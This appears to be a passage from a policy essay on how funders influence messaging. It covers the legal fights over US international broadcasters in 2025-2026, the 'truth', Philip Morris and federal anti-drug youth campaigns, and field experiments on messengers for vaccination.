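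The usual argument for protecting the broadcasters from political control is that foreign audiences would otherwise stop listening. Many of them live in countries where the state already controls the news, so another government's official line has little to offer them. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in court, argued in several court cases about the broadcasters that their independence was essential to their credibility and to the safety of their reporters. This is plausible, and it fits the general finding that people find a source less credible when it seems to have a motive to mislead them. But VOA's most-quoted figure, a weekly audience of about 354 million people in 2024, doesn't measure how many of them believed it.

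### Closing a newsroom without editing it

The closure of RFE/RL's Hungarian service shows the limits of a rule against officials editing reports. Lake said the service was closed because its reports had "undermined President Trump's foreign policy" by opposing Hungary's elected prime minister. Closing the service did not require any official to change those reports, and it affected what Hungarians could read much more than editing them would have.

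The same thing happened on a larger scale in March 2025. At a White House press event, VOA's bureau chief, Patsy Widakuswara, asked Trump about a possible expulsion of Palestinians from Gaza. He asked who she was with, and when she told him, he said, "Oh, no wonder." Two days later he signed an order that VOA's parent agency "shall be eliminated to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law". Officials put more than 1,000 VOA employees on paid leave, dismissed hundreds of contractors and cancelled grants to the nonprofit networks. Her question may not have caused the order, since conservatives had proposed dismantling the agency before the election. But the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal judge restores Voice of America's broadcast operations* notes that officials justified the cuts by citing their disagreement with the networks' content.

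RFE/RL's experience is the clearest example of how a funder can use a budget to get around a firewall. Congress had given it $142 million for the year, according to OPB's *Judge freezes Kari Lake's plan to shut down Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty* (2025), and in March Lake tried to withhold the remaining $77 million or so. After RFE/RL won a first court order, the agency made further payments conditional on a new grant agreement. One term would have let the agency decide who sat on RFE/RL's board, a power that Congress had repealed, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) pointed out. An organisation about to miss its payroll might well have accepted that term to get the money.

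RFE/RL went back to court instead. Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to pay April's funding on the previous month's terms, and on 18 July he ordered it to pay the rest of the year's funding. Radio World's *Judge Grants RFE/RL Injunction in Funding Suit* quotes him on the agency's "flagrant disregard for its funding responsibilities". The law protected RFE/RL, but the broadcaster needed at least three court orders to collect one year's appropriation.

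The networks could easily have lost. On 3 May 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the agency withhold grants from other networks while it appealed. The majority reasoned that the law required at most "grants enforceable as contracts", which the agency had already made. On this view, an unpaid network has an ordinary contract dispute and may have to take it to a different court. Bloomberg Government's *Split DC Circuit Blocks Court Orders Pausing Global Media Cuts* (2025) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's warning in dissent that the networks would "no longer exist in any meaningful form" by the time the cases ended. Even if a newsroom won its back pay two years later, it would already have lost its reporters and audience. Later in May the full appeals court restored the grants and rejected the government's argument about which court should hear the claims.

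The Open Technology Fund, another nonprofit that depends on the agency, waited longer than some other grantees for a ruling. In March 2026, a final ruling found that the agency had unlawfully ended the fund's grant and owed the fund $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026).

### Where the disputes stand in late 2026

VOA has won most of its cases but has not regained its newsroom. In March 2026 Lamberth ruled that Lake had never lawfully been acting chief executive, which voided her actions in that role between July and November 2025. Later that month he found the original shutdown "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered 1,042 employees back to work. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump's Botched Shuttering of Voice of America* (2026), an appeals court then paused the return to work, and in July 420 people were still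 at home on full pay, at a cost of about $1.6 million a week.

Save VOA, a campaign for the broadcaster, maintains a *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* that follows the case into the autumn. At a hearing in September, Lamberth asked the government's lawyers, "Why have you refused to tell me what happened to the agency?" He also asked how much the agency had spent of the $653 million that Congress had appropriated for 2026. VOA restarted its English website on 5 October after almost 19 months, but it was broadcasting in only eight languages, none of them English, compared with 49 before the shutdown. A week later the government argued that parts of the lawsuits were moot because the agency had since changed its policies.

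On 10 November, in a case about who may dismiss VOA's director, three appeals court judges unanimously held that the removal of Michael Abramowitz was illegal. Abramowitz had refused a transfer to Greenville, North Carolina, in August 2025, and officials tried to remove him without asking the advisory board. Hoyt (2026), in *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*, explains that they could not have asked it, because Trump had fired six of its seven members. Only Rubio remained, because he sits on the board automatically as secretary of state. Pillard, who wrote the opinion, called the law a "durable barrier" against breaches of the firewall, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*.

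This protection may be less durable than it appears. Trump emptied the board, so nobody can approve the director's dismissal. If he nominates six new members and the Senate confirms them, they could approve it the next day, and the dismissal would comply with the law as Congress wrote it. Until then, nobody can approve a new director either. The ruling does not settle the rest of the cuts, which are the subject of other lawsuits.

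Trump has also nominated Sarah Rogers, the State Department official in charge of the government's messaging abroad, to run the broadcasting agency at the same time. At her Senate hearing on 30 July, Rogers said she was open to restoring more language services, and Poulson reports that she promised to steer the networks away from "undermining" allied governments. Several senators worried that her appointment would make audiences doubt the networks' independence. If she held both jobs, one person would control both the news and the official message, as under the system Congress abandoned in 1999.

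### Words and budgets

A funder can control a newsroom's coverage directly, by ordering, blocking or rewriting reports. It can also use the budget to decide whether the newsroom exists, which languages it works in and how it is staffed. The firewall was written mainly to prevent direct control of coverage. It worked against Pack in 2020, when a judge could identify an official who was interfering in coverage and order him to stop.

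Budget cuts are harder to challenge in this way because they can have innocent reasons. Every agency has to choose among languages, and few people would call it censorship to close a service with no listeners. Yet an official who decides which few dozen journalists keep their jobs can shape coverage without instructing any of them, much as a funder can shape a debate by choosing among sincere experts. Widakuswara claims something like this happened at VOA. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, she wrote when US and Israeli forces attacked Iran in 2026 that VOA was broadcasting "almost exclusively the administration's point of view". She was not a neutral witness, since she was suing the agency at the time, but other VOA journalists similarly allege "viewpoint-based restrictions" on their reporting in a separate lawsuit, *Newhouse v. USAGM*, which the government has asked the court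 to dismiss. Knowing only that the US government pays for VOA would not tell a listener how its newsroom changed between 2024 and 2026.

The separation of powers was the main protection for the broadcasters' budgets. Congress had already appropriated the money, so the executive needed a legal reason to withhold it and usually didn't have one. Congress also kept funding the agency. In early 2026 Trump signed a spending bill that gave it half a billion dollars more than Lake had requested, though about a quarter less than it had received before, according to Stelter (2026), in *Judge says Kari Lake unlawfully ran USAGM, voids Voice of America layoffs*.

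Congress ended federal funding for American public radio and television in 2025. The money had gone through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit that Congress had chartered to stand between the government and the stations. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for the national networks, NPR and PBS, and accused them of bias. Judge Randolph Moss held in *NPR v. Trump* (2026) that the order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. MTPR's *Federal judge finds Trump violated free speech by ordering NPR defunded* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government may not use its power, "including the power of the purse", to punish speech it dislikes. The ruling could not bring back the money, because Congress had already cancelled $1.1 billion in July 2025 at the president's request, and the corporation had announced a month later that it would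 close.

Even before it closed, the corporation offered less protection than its design suggests. NPR had to ask the court to stop the corporation from following Trump's order and giving the money for the public radio satellite system to a new organisation instead of NPR. They settled after the judge indicated that he agreed with NPR. An intermediary that depends on the same funder as the broadcaster may give in to that funder before the broadcaster does.

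The harm from losing funding depends largely on an organisation's other income. McBride (2026), in *One year ago Congress killed the CPB*, puts the federal share of public media's income at about 16%, although some small stations lost half of their revenue. Kirby describes a much worse case at his former employer, the International Republican Institute, which belongs to the Endowment's family of organisations.

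| Organisation | Share of its income at stake | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US public media as a whole | About 16% | Most stations carried on, and donations replaced part of the money |
| Some small US stations | About half | They suffered the largest losses, with less wealthy donors to turn to |
| International Republican Institute | About 70% | It cut 85% of its staff and closed most of its overseas offices |
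| RFE/RL | Almost all | It went to court repeatedly to collect one year's money |

A firewall can therefore protect a budget as long as Congress has already appropriated the money and a court will enforce the law quickly. It can't make Congress renew the money, and a strong charter couldn't do that for a government AI institute with only one source of funds. Multi-year funding would extend the protection a little, but Congress took back public media's money even though it had approved it two years in advance.

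### Is the Endowment an arm of policy?

The National Endowment for Democracy is one step further removed from the government. Congress funds it, and it passes some of the money to four institutes affiliated with the two main parties, business and organised labour. The institutes operate independently.

Critics think this distance is mostly for show. In *Congress's political action arm drops call for injunction against Trump admin*, Poulson cites the role of Walter Raymond Jr., a former senior CIA official who helped to found the Endowment and oversaw its early work. Poulson also cites the law that created the Endowment, under which it "shall consult with the Department of State" before it begins any overseas programme, and argues that the Endowment has played a central part in preparing the overthrow of governments that Washington opposed.

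The Endowment's origins are suggestive, but they are too old to show much about who picks its grants today. Its duty to consult the State Department is a more serious concern, although an organisation can consult and then ignore the advice. In March 2026 the Endowment sued the administration for withholding its funds, which an organisation under the executive's control would not normally do. A week after the Endowment asked for an injunction, Rogers wrote to ask whether it had complied with the duty to consult and to request a list of planned recipients. Part of its $315 million arrived on 30 March, and the Endowment dropped its request the next day.

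The Endowment's chief executive, Damon Wilson, told the court that it was committed to "continuing to consult the Executive Branch and Congress", especially on places that matter to policymakers, such as Iran, Venezuela and Cuba. His statement partly supports the critics' point, but he was trying to get the money released and had good reason to stress how useful the Endowment was to the government.

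The opposite complaint is also common. Independent Sentinel's *81 House GOP Voted for Far-Left, Anti-Trump NED* reproduces an article by James Pierson, who accuses the Endowment of "running its own renegade foreign policy". For example, he says it wanted the war in Ukraine to continue until Russia withdrew, while Trump wanted a negotiated peace. Both complaints make sense if the Endowment follows the foreign policy that the two parties in Congress used to share, whoever is president. It would then be independent of any one administration but not of the United States. Kirby, who broadly sympathises with its mission, thinks this consensus is disappearing and that the Endowment now depends too heavily on a single appropriation.

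The more immediate problem for audiences abroad is that they may no longer be able to find out whom the Endowment funds. According to Poulson, in 2025 it retreated from its founding commitment to openness about its overseas work, citing a "duty of care". The phrase suggests concern for its grantees' safety, and some of them probably are in danger from their own governments. The Home Office gave a similar reason for not naming its community partners. But if the Endowment does not name its grantees, people who read a local newspaper or listen to a campaigner it pays would be in much the same position as RFE/RL's listeners before 1972, even though the Endowment's own budget is public.

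## Youth smoking and drug campaigns by three kinds of sponsor

Three national campaigns addressed American teenagers about smoking or drugs at about the same time. Tobacco companies paid for "truth", an anti-smoking campaign, because they had agreed to do so to settle lawsuits. They could not decide each year whether to keep paying, as Congress could with its broadcasters. The White House drug office ran the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign with public money, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran its own advertisements under the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." Researchers surveyed thousands of teenagers about each campaign, so there is far more evidence about the audience here than for RICU.

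### Industry money that the industry did not control

In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled their cases against the tobacco companies for $206 billion over the first 25 years. The settlement also set up a nonprofit organisation to reduce tobacco use, which became the American Legacy Foundation (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, *Getting to the Truth*, 2002). In 2002 six of its eleven directors held state office, including two governors and two attorneys general. The others were four health experts and a student, and none of them came from a tobacco company.

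Legacy launched "truth" in February 2000, after about 30 years without systematic national advertising against tobacco, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions*. The previous campaign was also paid for by others. From 1967, a rule that broadcasters must air both sides of a controversy gave health groups roughly one free advertisement for every three that cigarette companies bought. When Congress took cigarette advertising off television and radio in 1971, broadcasters no longer had to air the health groups' advertisements, and smoking began to rise again.

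After that, states ran their own campaigns and had to defend them in every budget. Minnesota paid for the first one with a cigarette tax. Tobacco consumption per person fell by 26% while the programme ran, more than the national average. The tobacco industry recruited grocers and unions as allies, more than tripled its spending on lobbying and gave money to governors' election campaigns. In 1993 Governor Arne Carlson ended the media campaign, citing a fiscal crisis, although his own administration's figures showed a large reserve. It is hard to say how much the industry influenced this decision. It gave Carlson's committee less than $5,000, and health groups barely fought the cut.

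Florida's health department created the original "truth" campaign in 1998 as part of a $78 million programme. By 2003 the state was giving it only $1 million, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*. Legacy took the idea national with money that no governor or legislature had to approve. Even so, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) note in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* that funding for "truth" had fallen by more than half since its peak in 2001.

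The companies had also obtained a clause in the settlement that barred Legacy from using its public education fund for personal attacks on any person or company, or for their "vilification". The clause was awkward for "truth", because its advertisements were largely about the companies. One of them, "Body Bags", showed young people taking action against the industry over a product that killed 1,200 people a day. Lorillard, another cigarette maker, claimed that Legacy's advertisements broke the clause, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Legacy.

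The funding was at arm's length, since the companies could not edit the foundation's scripts or choose its staff. But a clause let them make the foundation defend its scripts in court. Such a clause may soften even some advertisements that are never challenged in court, because a cautious lawyer will review them first.

### What "truth" changed

Legacy assumed that teenagers smoke partly to look independent, so its "truth" campaign presented the tobacco industry as something to rebel against. Ten months after the campaign began, 75% of people aged 12 to 17 could describe at least one of its advertisements, and 66% could describe one of Philip Morris's.

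A journal article also called *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) compared telephone surveys of this age group from before the launch (3,439 people) and ten months later (6,233). Agreement with the campaign's central claims had shifted in the intended direction by between 6.6% and 26.4%, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on such campaigns. Respondents who had seen more of the advertisements tended to hold stronger views, but teenagers who already disliked cigarette companies may simply have remembered the advertisements better.

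Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking*, relied less on memory by comparing smoking trends with the amount of "truth" advertising broadcast in different places. They used a national school survey of about 50,000 students. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews programmes, reports that smoking fell by 3.2% a year from 1997 to 1999 and by 6.8% a year from 2000 to 2002, and that the relationship with the dose of advertising was statistically significant. The faster fall alone is weak evidence that the advertising worked, because the settlement had also restricted tobacco marketing. The dose relationship is better evidence, although cities, which received more of the advertising, tended to have less smoking anyway.

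Davis and colleagues followed the same students from 2000 to 2002. Among students who did not smoke at the start, those who often saw the "truth" campaign had 25% lower odds of having smoked in the month before the final survey than those who rarely saw it. The researchers adjusted for age, friends who smoked, risk-taking and many other differences. They also weighted the results to account for dropouts, since only 47% of the 34,740 students completed all three surveys.

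The main reason for caution is that the study began as an experiment but ended up comparing individuals by what they remembered. The researchers randomly assigned some communities to receive extra "truth" advertising, but the extra broadcasts hardly changed how many students said they had seen the campaign, and smoking outcomes did not differ significantly between the communities. With only seven communities, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

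The research review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* cites an estimate that the "truth" campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. A later paper, *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*, gives the figure as "more than 450,000" and omits the "may". Some of these young people may only have started later. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no evidence that seeing "truth" or state campaigns on television in the last year of school affected whether people had started smoking by 19 or 20.

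Legacy also had a stake in these results. Its president, Cheryl Healton, and its chief operating officer, Lyndon Haviland, co-authored both the 2002 and 2005 articles. Drug trials sponsored by manufacturers have the same conflict of interest. It is less of a concern for the 2005 article because the smoking figures came from a survey that Legacy did not run.

### Philip Morris tells teenagers not to smoke

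Philip Morris's first advertisements against youth smoking appeared in December 1998, a month after the settlement. The company planned to spend about $100 million in the first year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. *Consider the Source* notes that the company's own youth smoking prevention department produced the advertisements. They showed confident teenagers explaining why they did not smoke, and neglected addiction and long-term illness.

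Legacy's survey scored each advertisement out of 4, with one point each for convincing the viewer, catching their attention, giving good reasons not to smoke and leading to a conversation with friends. Teenagers who had ruled out smoking gave Philip Morris's advertisements an average of 2.73, almost as much as the 2.86 they gave "truth". The company's advertisements scored lowest among current smokers, the teenagers who most needed persuading, with an average of 2.05 compared with 2.62 for "truth".

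Some of the evidence suggests that the campaign did harm. In their 2002 article, Farrelly and colleagues found that teenagers who had seen the advertisements were more open to smoking, and they called the campaign counterproductive. Davis and colleagues found that, among students with no plans to smoke soon, those who often saw the advertisements had 76% higher odds of forming such a plan than those who rarely saw them. But they found no link between how often students saw the advertisements and the other four measures of intention, or starting to smoke. Low-risk students who remembered the campaign even had stronger anti-smoking attitudes on three questions.

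Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company–Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth Smoking-Related Beliefs*, had a better way to measure exposure. They used television ratings from 75 media markets to estimate how many company advertisements an average teenager in each place would have seen, so nobody's memory could distort the figures. They then matched these estimates with surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002. As the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reports, they adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising. Public research agencies and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the study. (The charity's president had been Legacy's vice-chair in 2002.)

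The advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to smoking. For those that encouraged parents to talk to their children, Wakefield and colleagues found that each additional viewing was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month (95% confidence interval 4% to 19%), and older students seemed most affected. This is a correlation, and a company might have advertised more where teenage smoking was already a problem. "Think. Don't Smoke" probably prevented very little smoking, but the evidence that it caused any is much weaker.

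Philip Morris stopped its anti-smoking television advertisements for teenagers in 2002 but planned to keep addressing parents, according to *Philip Morris' Termination of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads Is Positive Step* (Myers, 2002).

Carolyn Levy directed a cigarette company's youth smoking prevention programmes. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* quotes Wakefield and colleagues' account of her testimony at a trial, where she admitted that the programmes aimed to delay smoking until the age of 18, whereas public health campaigns want people never to start. This aim partly explains why the company would pay for the programmes. Her admission is easier to believe because it did not help the company, though it is also roughly what one would expect from a business that sells cigarettes legally to adults.

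In the 1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, promoted a youth programme called "Helping Youth Decide". The National Cancer Institute says the industry introduced it to draw attention away from Minnesota's campaign. Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements may have improved the company's reputation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a 2009 finding that young people who remembered them thought better of cigarette companies.

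### A billion dollars against marijuana

The US government spent nearly $1 billion on its anti-drug campaign between 1998 and 2004. The federal drug office supervised the campaign, and advertising agencies working with the nonprofit Partnership for a Drug-Free America made most of the advertisements without charge. The advertisements taught teenagers how to refuse drugs, presented sport and other interests as alternatives, or warned of the consequences of drug use.

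Congress required an evaluation, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a government research agency, commissioned it. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises the results, which Hornik and colleagues had published in 2008. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of young people aged 9 to 18 at home, and returned three times over the next few years. They reached 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the last. For most of each interview, participants heard recorded questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so that nobody nearby would know their answers. The interviewers also played them recent campaign advertisements and asked which they remembered.

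The campaign reached its audience, who typically saw two or three anti-drug advertisements a week. But marijuana use did not fall between 2000 and 2004, and young people who had seen more of the advertisements were no more opposed to the drug than those who had seen fewer. Some later answers were slightly worse among those who had seen more. In the next survey round, 78.4% of those who had seen twelve or more advertisements a month said they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 82.3% of those who had seen fewer than four.

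Hornik and Jacobsohn call this evidence of harm tentative. GAO auditors, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, reported that greater exposure was associated with more young people starting marijuana in one round of the survey. Over the whole campaign, the association appeared in some subgroups, such as girls, but not among young people overall.

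Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the campaign added little to what teenagers had already heard at school and at home. The possible harm is harder to explain, but they think so many warnings may have made teenagers think everyone else was using drugs. Neither explanation depends on teenagers distrusting the government.

### Anti-drug storylines for credit

The drug office also influenced ordinary television programmes. Networks that sold it advertising time had to match each purchase with free time for public service messages. The office let them meet part of this requirement with anti-drug storylines in their dramas and comedies. Each storyline it accepted freed advertising time that the network could sell to someone else. Officials or their contractors looked at scripts, sometimes before broadcast. Viewers were not told about the arrangement until the online magazine Salon exposed it in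 2000.

This was covert funding, although the office never had to pay a scriptwriter. The networks could say that their writers controlled the scripts, but the office decided which scripts earned credit. A producer who knew what the office liked would not have needed instructions. Hornik's survey measured exposure to advertisements, so it does not show whether the storylines influenced anyone.

### Why the results do not isolate the messenger

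The three sponsors ran very different advertisements, which makes it hard to justify ranking the independent foundation first, the government second and the cigarette company last.

| | "truth" | Anti-drug campaign | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Tobacco companies, under a legal settlement | The US government | Philip Morris |
| Who controlled the message | Legacy, subject to the vilification clause | The White House drug office | Philip Morris |
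| Typical content | Rebellious teenagers exposing the industry | Ways to refuse drugs, alternatives and harms | Committed non-smokers giving their reasons |
| Main audience | Ages 12 to 17, open to smoking | Ages 9 to 18 | Teenagers already unlikely to smoke |
| Measured result | Less smoking, at least in the short term | No benefit, perhaps slight harm | No clear effect on smoking |

The drug campaign was also about a different product, and there was no marijuana company for teenagers to rebel against. Davis and colleagues did not measure whether students knew who had paid for the advertisements, so their results could reflect the advertisements' content alone.

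Two other campaigns help to separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the content. Florida's health department ran the original "truth" campaign, and youth smoking fell there too. The Food and Drug Administration, a federal agency, later ran "The Real Cost". In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) found that young people with more exposure to the campaign had lower odds of starting to smoke. These findings are observational, but they make it unlikely that American teenagers ignore all government-funded campaigns.

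There is less agreement about the content. Legacy's 2002 report found that teenagers responded best to advertisements about the industry's behaviour and about long-term illness. It also cites a study by Pechmann and Reibling in which the most persuasive advertisements, such as Vermont's, showed attractive young people refusing a cigarette. Philip Morris used a version of that approach with much less success. Teenagers may have doubted the company, or its advertisements may have been worse. Researchers could test this by showing the same advertisement to different teenagers under different sponsors' names, as Hovland and Weiss did with their articles.

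Even that experiment would miss the sponsor's influence over what an ad says, because it would hold the script constant. Philip Morris, for example, was unlikely to broadcast "Body Bags". A company can pay for accurate, well-made warnings about its product and still leave out the one that would hurt it most. When the public decides who should run a campaign, this influence may matter more than how viewers react to the sponsor's name at the end of an ad.

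### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, funded the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. On paper it somewhat resembled Legacy, because it was a separate nonprofit that used tobacco money to reduce smoking, and its rules promised it control over its own research and publications. Its first president, Derek Yach, was a former World Health Organization (WHO) official who had worked on the international tobacco treaty.

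The WHO said it would not work with the foundation and advised governments not to either. The deans of a number of American and Canadian public health schools also refused its money. They objected that a company still selling cigarettes had a conflict of interest in funding research on how to end smoking. Neither a promise of editorial freedom nor Yach's record resolved this objection.

There is a reasonable case for the funding, since research on helping smokers to quit needs money and other scientists can check a published result whoever paid for it. But Philip Morris International sells heated tobacco products as an alternative to cigarettes, so it stood to gain from research on switching. The company could have benefited without interfering with any researcher if the foundation funded more work on switching products than on taxes or advertising bans. This would be the "industrial selection"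 that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe.

The two foundations differed most in who set the terms. State attorneys general obtained Legacy's money from companies they were suing, and public officials sat on its board. Philip Morris International gave voluntarily and chose a recipient whose purpose suited its business, as a company might choose an advocacy group in tobacco or AI. Because the WHO and the leading public health schools refused to work with Philip Morris International's foundation, it lacked the partners whose names would have helped most to make its findings believable.

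## Messengers for Covid-19 vaccination

Vaccination researchers have come closer than those who studied the smoking and drug campaigns to separating the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message. In several field experiments, a government or research team supplied the message, and either the messengers or the recipients were assigned at random.

### Celebrities who lent out their accounts

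The most detailed of these experiments took place before Covid-19, when Indonesia was trying to raise childhood immunisation. In 2015 and 2016, for *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (2023), Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues recruited 37 musicians, actors, officials and other well-known Twitter users, along with nine organisations. Together they had about 11 million followers. Each agreed to let an app post up to 33 messages from their account, chosen at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved. The celebrities could choose formal or casual Indonesian but could not edit the messages. They could veto a message, but none did.

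The design relied on how Twitter displayed retweets, the messages that users pass on to their own followers. A retweet showed who had written the message and who had just passed it on, but nobody in between. The researchers posted some messages directly from a celebrity's account. They posted others from an ordinary user's account, usually a student's, and had the celebrity retweet them. If a fan then passed the message on, the fan's followers saw the celebrity's name only if the celebrity had posted it directly. Messages that carried the name received 72% more likes and retweets. The researchers also ran a smaller test in which they chose which fans passed the message on. Its estimate was similar but not statistically significant.

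The celebrities' direct followers knew the celebrity was involved either way, but they liked or retweeted a message three times as often when the celebrity seemed to have written it. Alatas and colleagues conclude that celebrities need to "speak in their own voice". But none of these celebrities had written the messages, so sharing increased because they appeared to speak for themselves. Their followers were in much the same position as people who saw the EPA's Thunderclap message on a friend's account.

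The researchers also randomly added a source, such as the Ministry of Health's Twitter handle, to some messages. This cut retweets by 27%, which was only just statistically significant. (An earlier draft, *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), reported a 50% fall for messages that celebrities retweeted.) They suggest that people share information partly to show that they can recognise what is good, which is harder to show when the source is visible. A reader could trust a message more because of its source and still not pass it on. But a campaign manager whose success depends on shares has a reason to leave out the ministry's name.

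People who share a message do not necessarily act on it. Alatas and colleagues telephoned 2,441 followers after half of the celebrities had posted and before the others began. Seeing 15 more campaign messages increased recognition of the campaign's hashtag by about a fifth, but fewer than one in ten respondents had heard of it. About 58% knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, which matters to Muslims because of a rumour that the vaccines contain pig products. The extra messages raised that share by two or three percentage points, though this result was statistically weak. They made no detectable difference to three other kinds of knowledge. Respondents who had seen more messages reported more vaccinations among their friends and neighbours. The researchers found no effect on whether respondents had vaccinated their own children, but the survey was too small to rule one out.

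### Doctors and people who are not doctors

*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) measured behaviour directly, but studied travel rather than vaccination. In late 2020, doctors and nurses used their phones to record 20-second videos asking people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. The researchers showed the videos as Facebook advertisements in randomly chosen postal areas of 13 US states, covering three-quarters of the areas in some counties and a quarter in others. The videos reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas.

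Location data from Facebook users' phones showed that the distance people travelled in the three days before each holiday fell by about one percentage point more in the heavily targeted counties. On the holidays themselves, just as many people left home. Over the two weeks that began five days after each holiday, recorded infections were 3.5% lower in the targeted postal areas (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%). That is a surprisingly large fall for such a small change in travel, though the true effect could be much smaller.

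The researchers found no significant difference between Republican and Democratic counties. But they had excluded 60 rural counties with strong support for Donald Trump from the Christmas campaign, because some hostile comments at Thanksgiving had made them worry about a backlash.

The comparison areas received no videos, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors and nurses were more effective than other speakers would have been with the same script. Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, addressed this question by varying both the speaker and the message in an experiment with Black and White American men without a college education. Lay speakers who resembled the participants did most to increase demand for vaccination, especially among the men who were least willing to begin with. The American Economic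 Association's *Improving vaccine messaging* (2024) adds that videos from experts of the same race or experts who seemed empathetic could also be effective for some viewers.

Alsan and Eichmeyer describe this as a trade-off between an expert's qualifications and a lay speaker's social closeness to the audience. In Lupia's terms, a viewer may think a man like himself knows less than a doctor but is more likely to share his interests. The preference for lay speakers worked out well here because they recommended what doctors also recommended, but it would also help a lay speaker who was wrong.

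### Donald Trump's endorsement

In October 2021, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues spent $100,000 showing millions of American YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump's comments about the vaccine in Fox News interviews. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) estimates that this led to 103 more vaccinations in the average treated county. That comes to about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at roughly a dollar per additional vaccination.

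The evidence for this impressively low price is weak. Larsen and colleagues report a one-tailed P value of 0.097, which means that if the advertisements had no effect, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large almost one time in ten. A test that allowed for effects in either direction would give a probability of about one in five.

Smaller studies of people's intentions have had mixed results. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters either a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of a public health expert presenting facts about it, or a control. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to say that they intended to get vaccinated rather than that they did not. But *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination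 hesitancy?* describes an April 2021 trial with unvaccinated people in which a Trump endorsement had no clear advantage over every alternative. By then half of American adults had been vaccinated, and the rest were harder to persuade.

Political endorsements can also backfire. According to *Endorsements vs. information*, Trump's endorsement in October 2020 increased support among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats. In April 2021, endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden put off unvaccinated people in both parties, which surprised the researchers. Information about how well the vaccines worked raised vaccination intentions similarly among strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

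Larsen and colleagues call Trump's message "counter-stereotypical", since people did not expect his side of politics to promote vaccines. It was not much of a statement against interest, however, because US regulators authorised the first vaccines while he was president and he could claim some of the credit. His supporters may also have followed him out of loyalty. Robertson and colleagues cite polls in which Trump voters trusted his medical advice more than that of experts. Testing an advertisement that shows only Trump cannot establish whether viewers responded out of loyalty or because the message surprised them.

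### Telling people what doctors think

Another approach is to report what doctors as a group think, instead of relying on a persuasive individual. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) suspected that media reports were giving people in the Czech Republic a false impression that doctors were divided over the vaccines. They told some people how many doctors trusted the vaccines. These people were more likely to get vaccinated than those who weren't told, and the researchers describe the increase as persistent. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites the trial as evidence that such messages also work on topics other than climate change, the subject of most earlier research.

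Other experiments on consensus have measured attitudes, with mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* describes a US experiment in which a message about the consensus improved attitudes to vaccination and weakened belief in the discredited link with autism. The sample was small and unrepresentative of the population.

*Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a later set of studies conducted in December 2021, found that people who thought experts agreed were much more likely to support vaccination, but found no evidence that this perception caused their support. People who already favour a vaccine may assume that experts do too. Timing might explain some of the difference from the Czech result. By the end of 2021 vaccines were free and plentiful in many countries, and people who were still refusing them may have had reasons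 that a figure about doctors' views did not address.

Reporting what doctors believe as a group has an advantage over hiring one doctor to speak, because the funder can't pick the one in ten who agrees with it. The funder still decides whom to count as an expert and how to word the survey question.

| Study | What differed between the groups | What the researchers measured | What could explain the result |
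|---|---|---|---|
| Alatas and colleagues | Whether readers could see a celebrity's name | Likes and retweets | The celebrity's endorsement |
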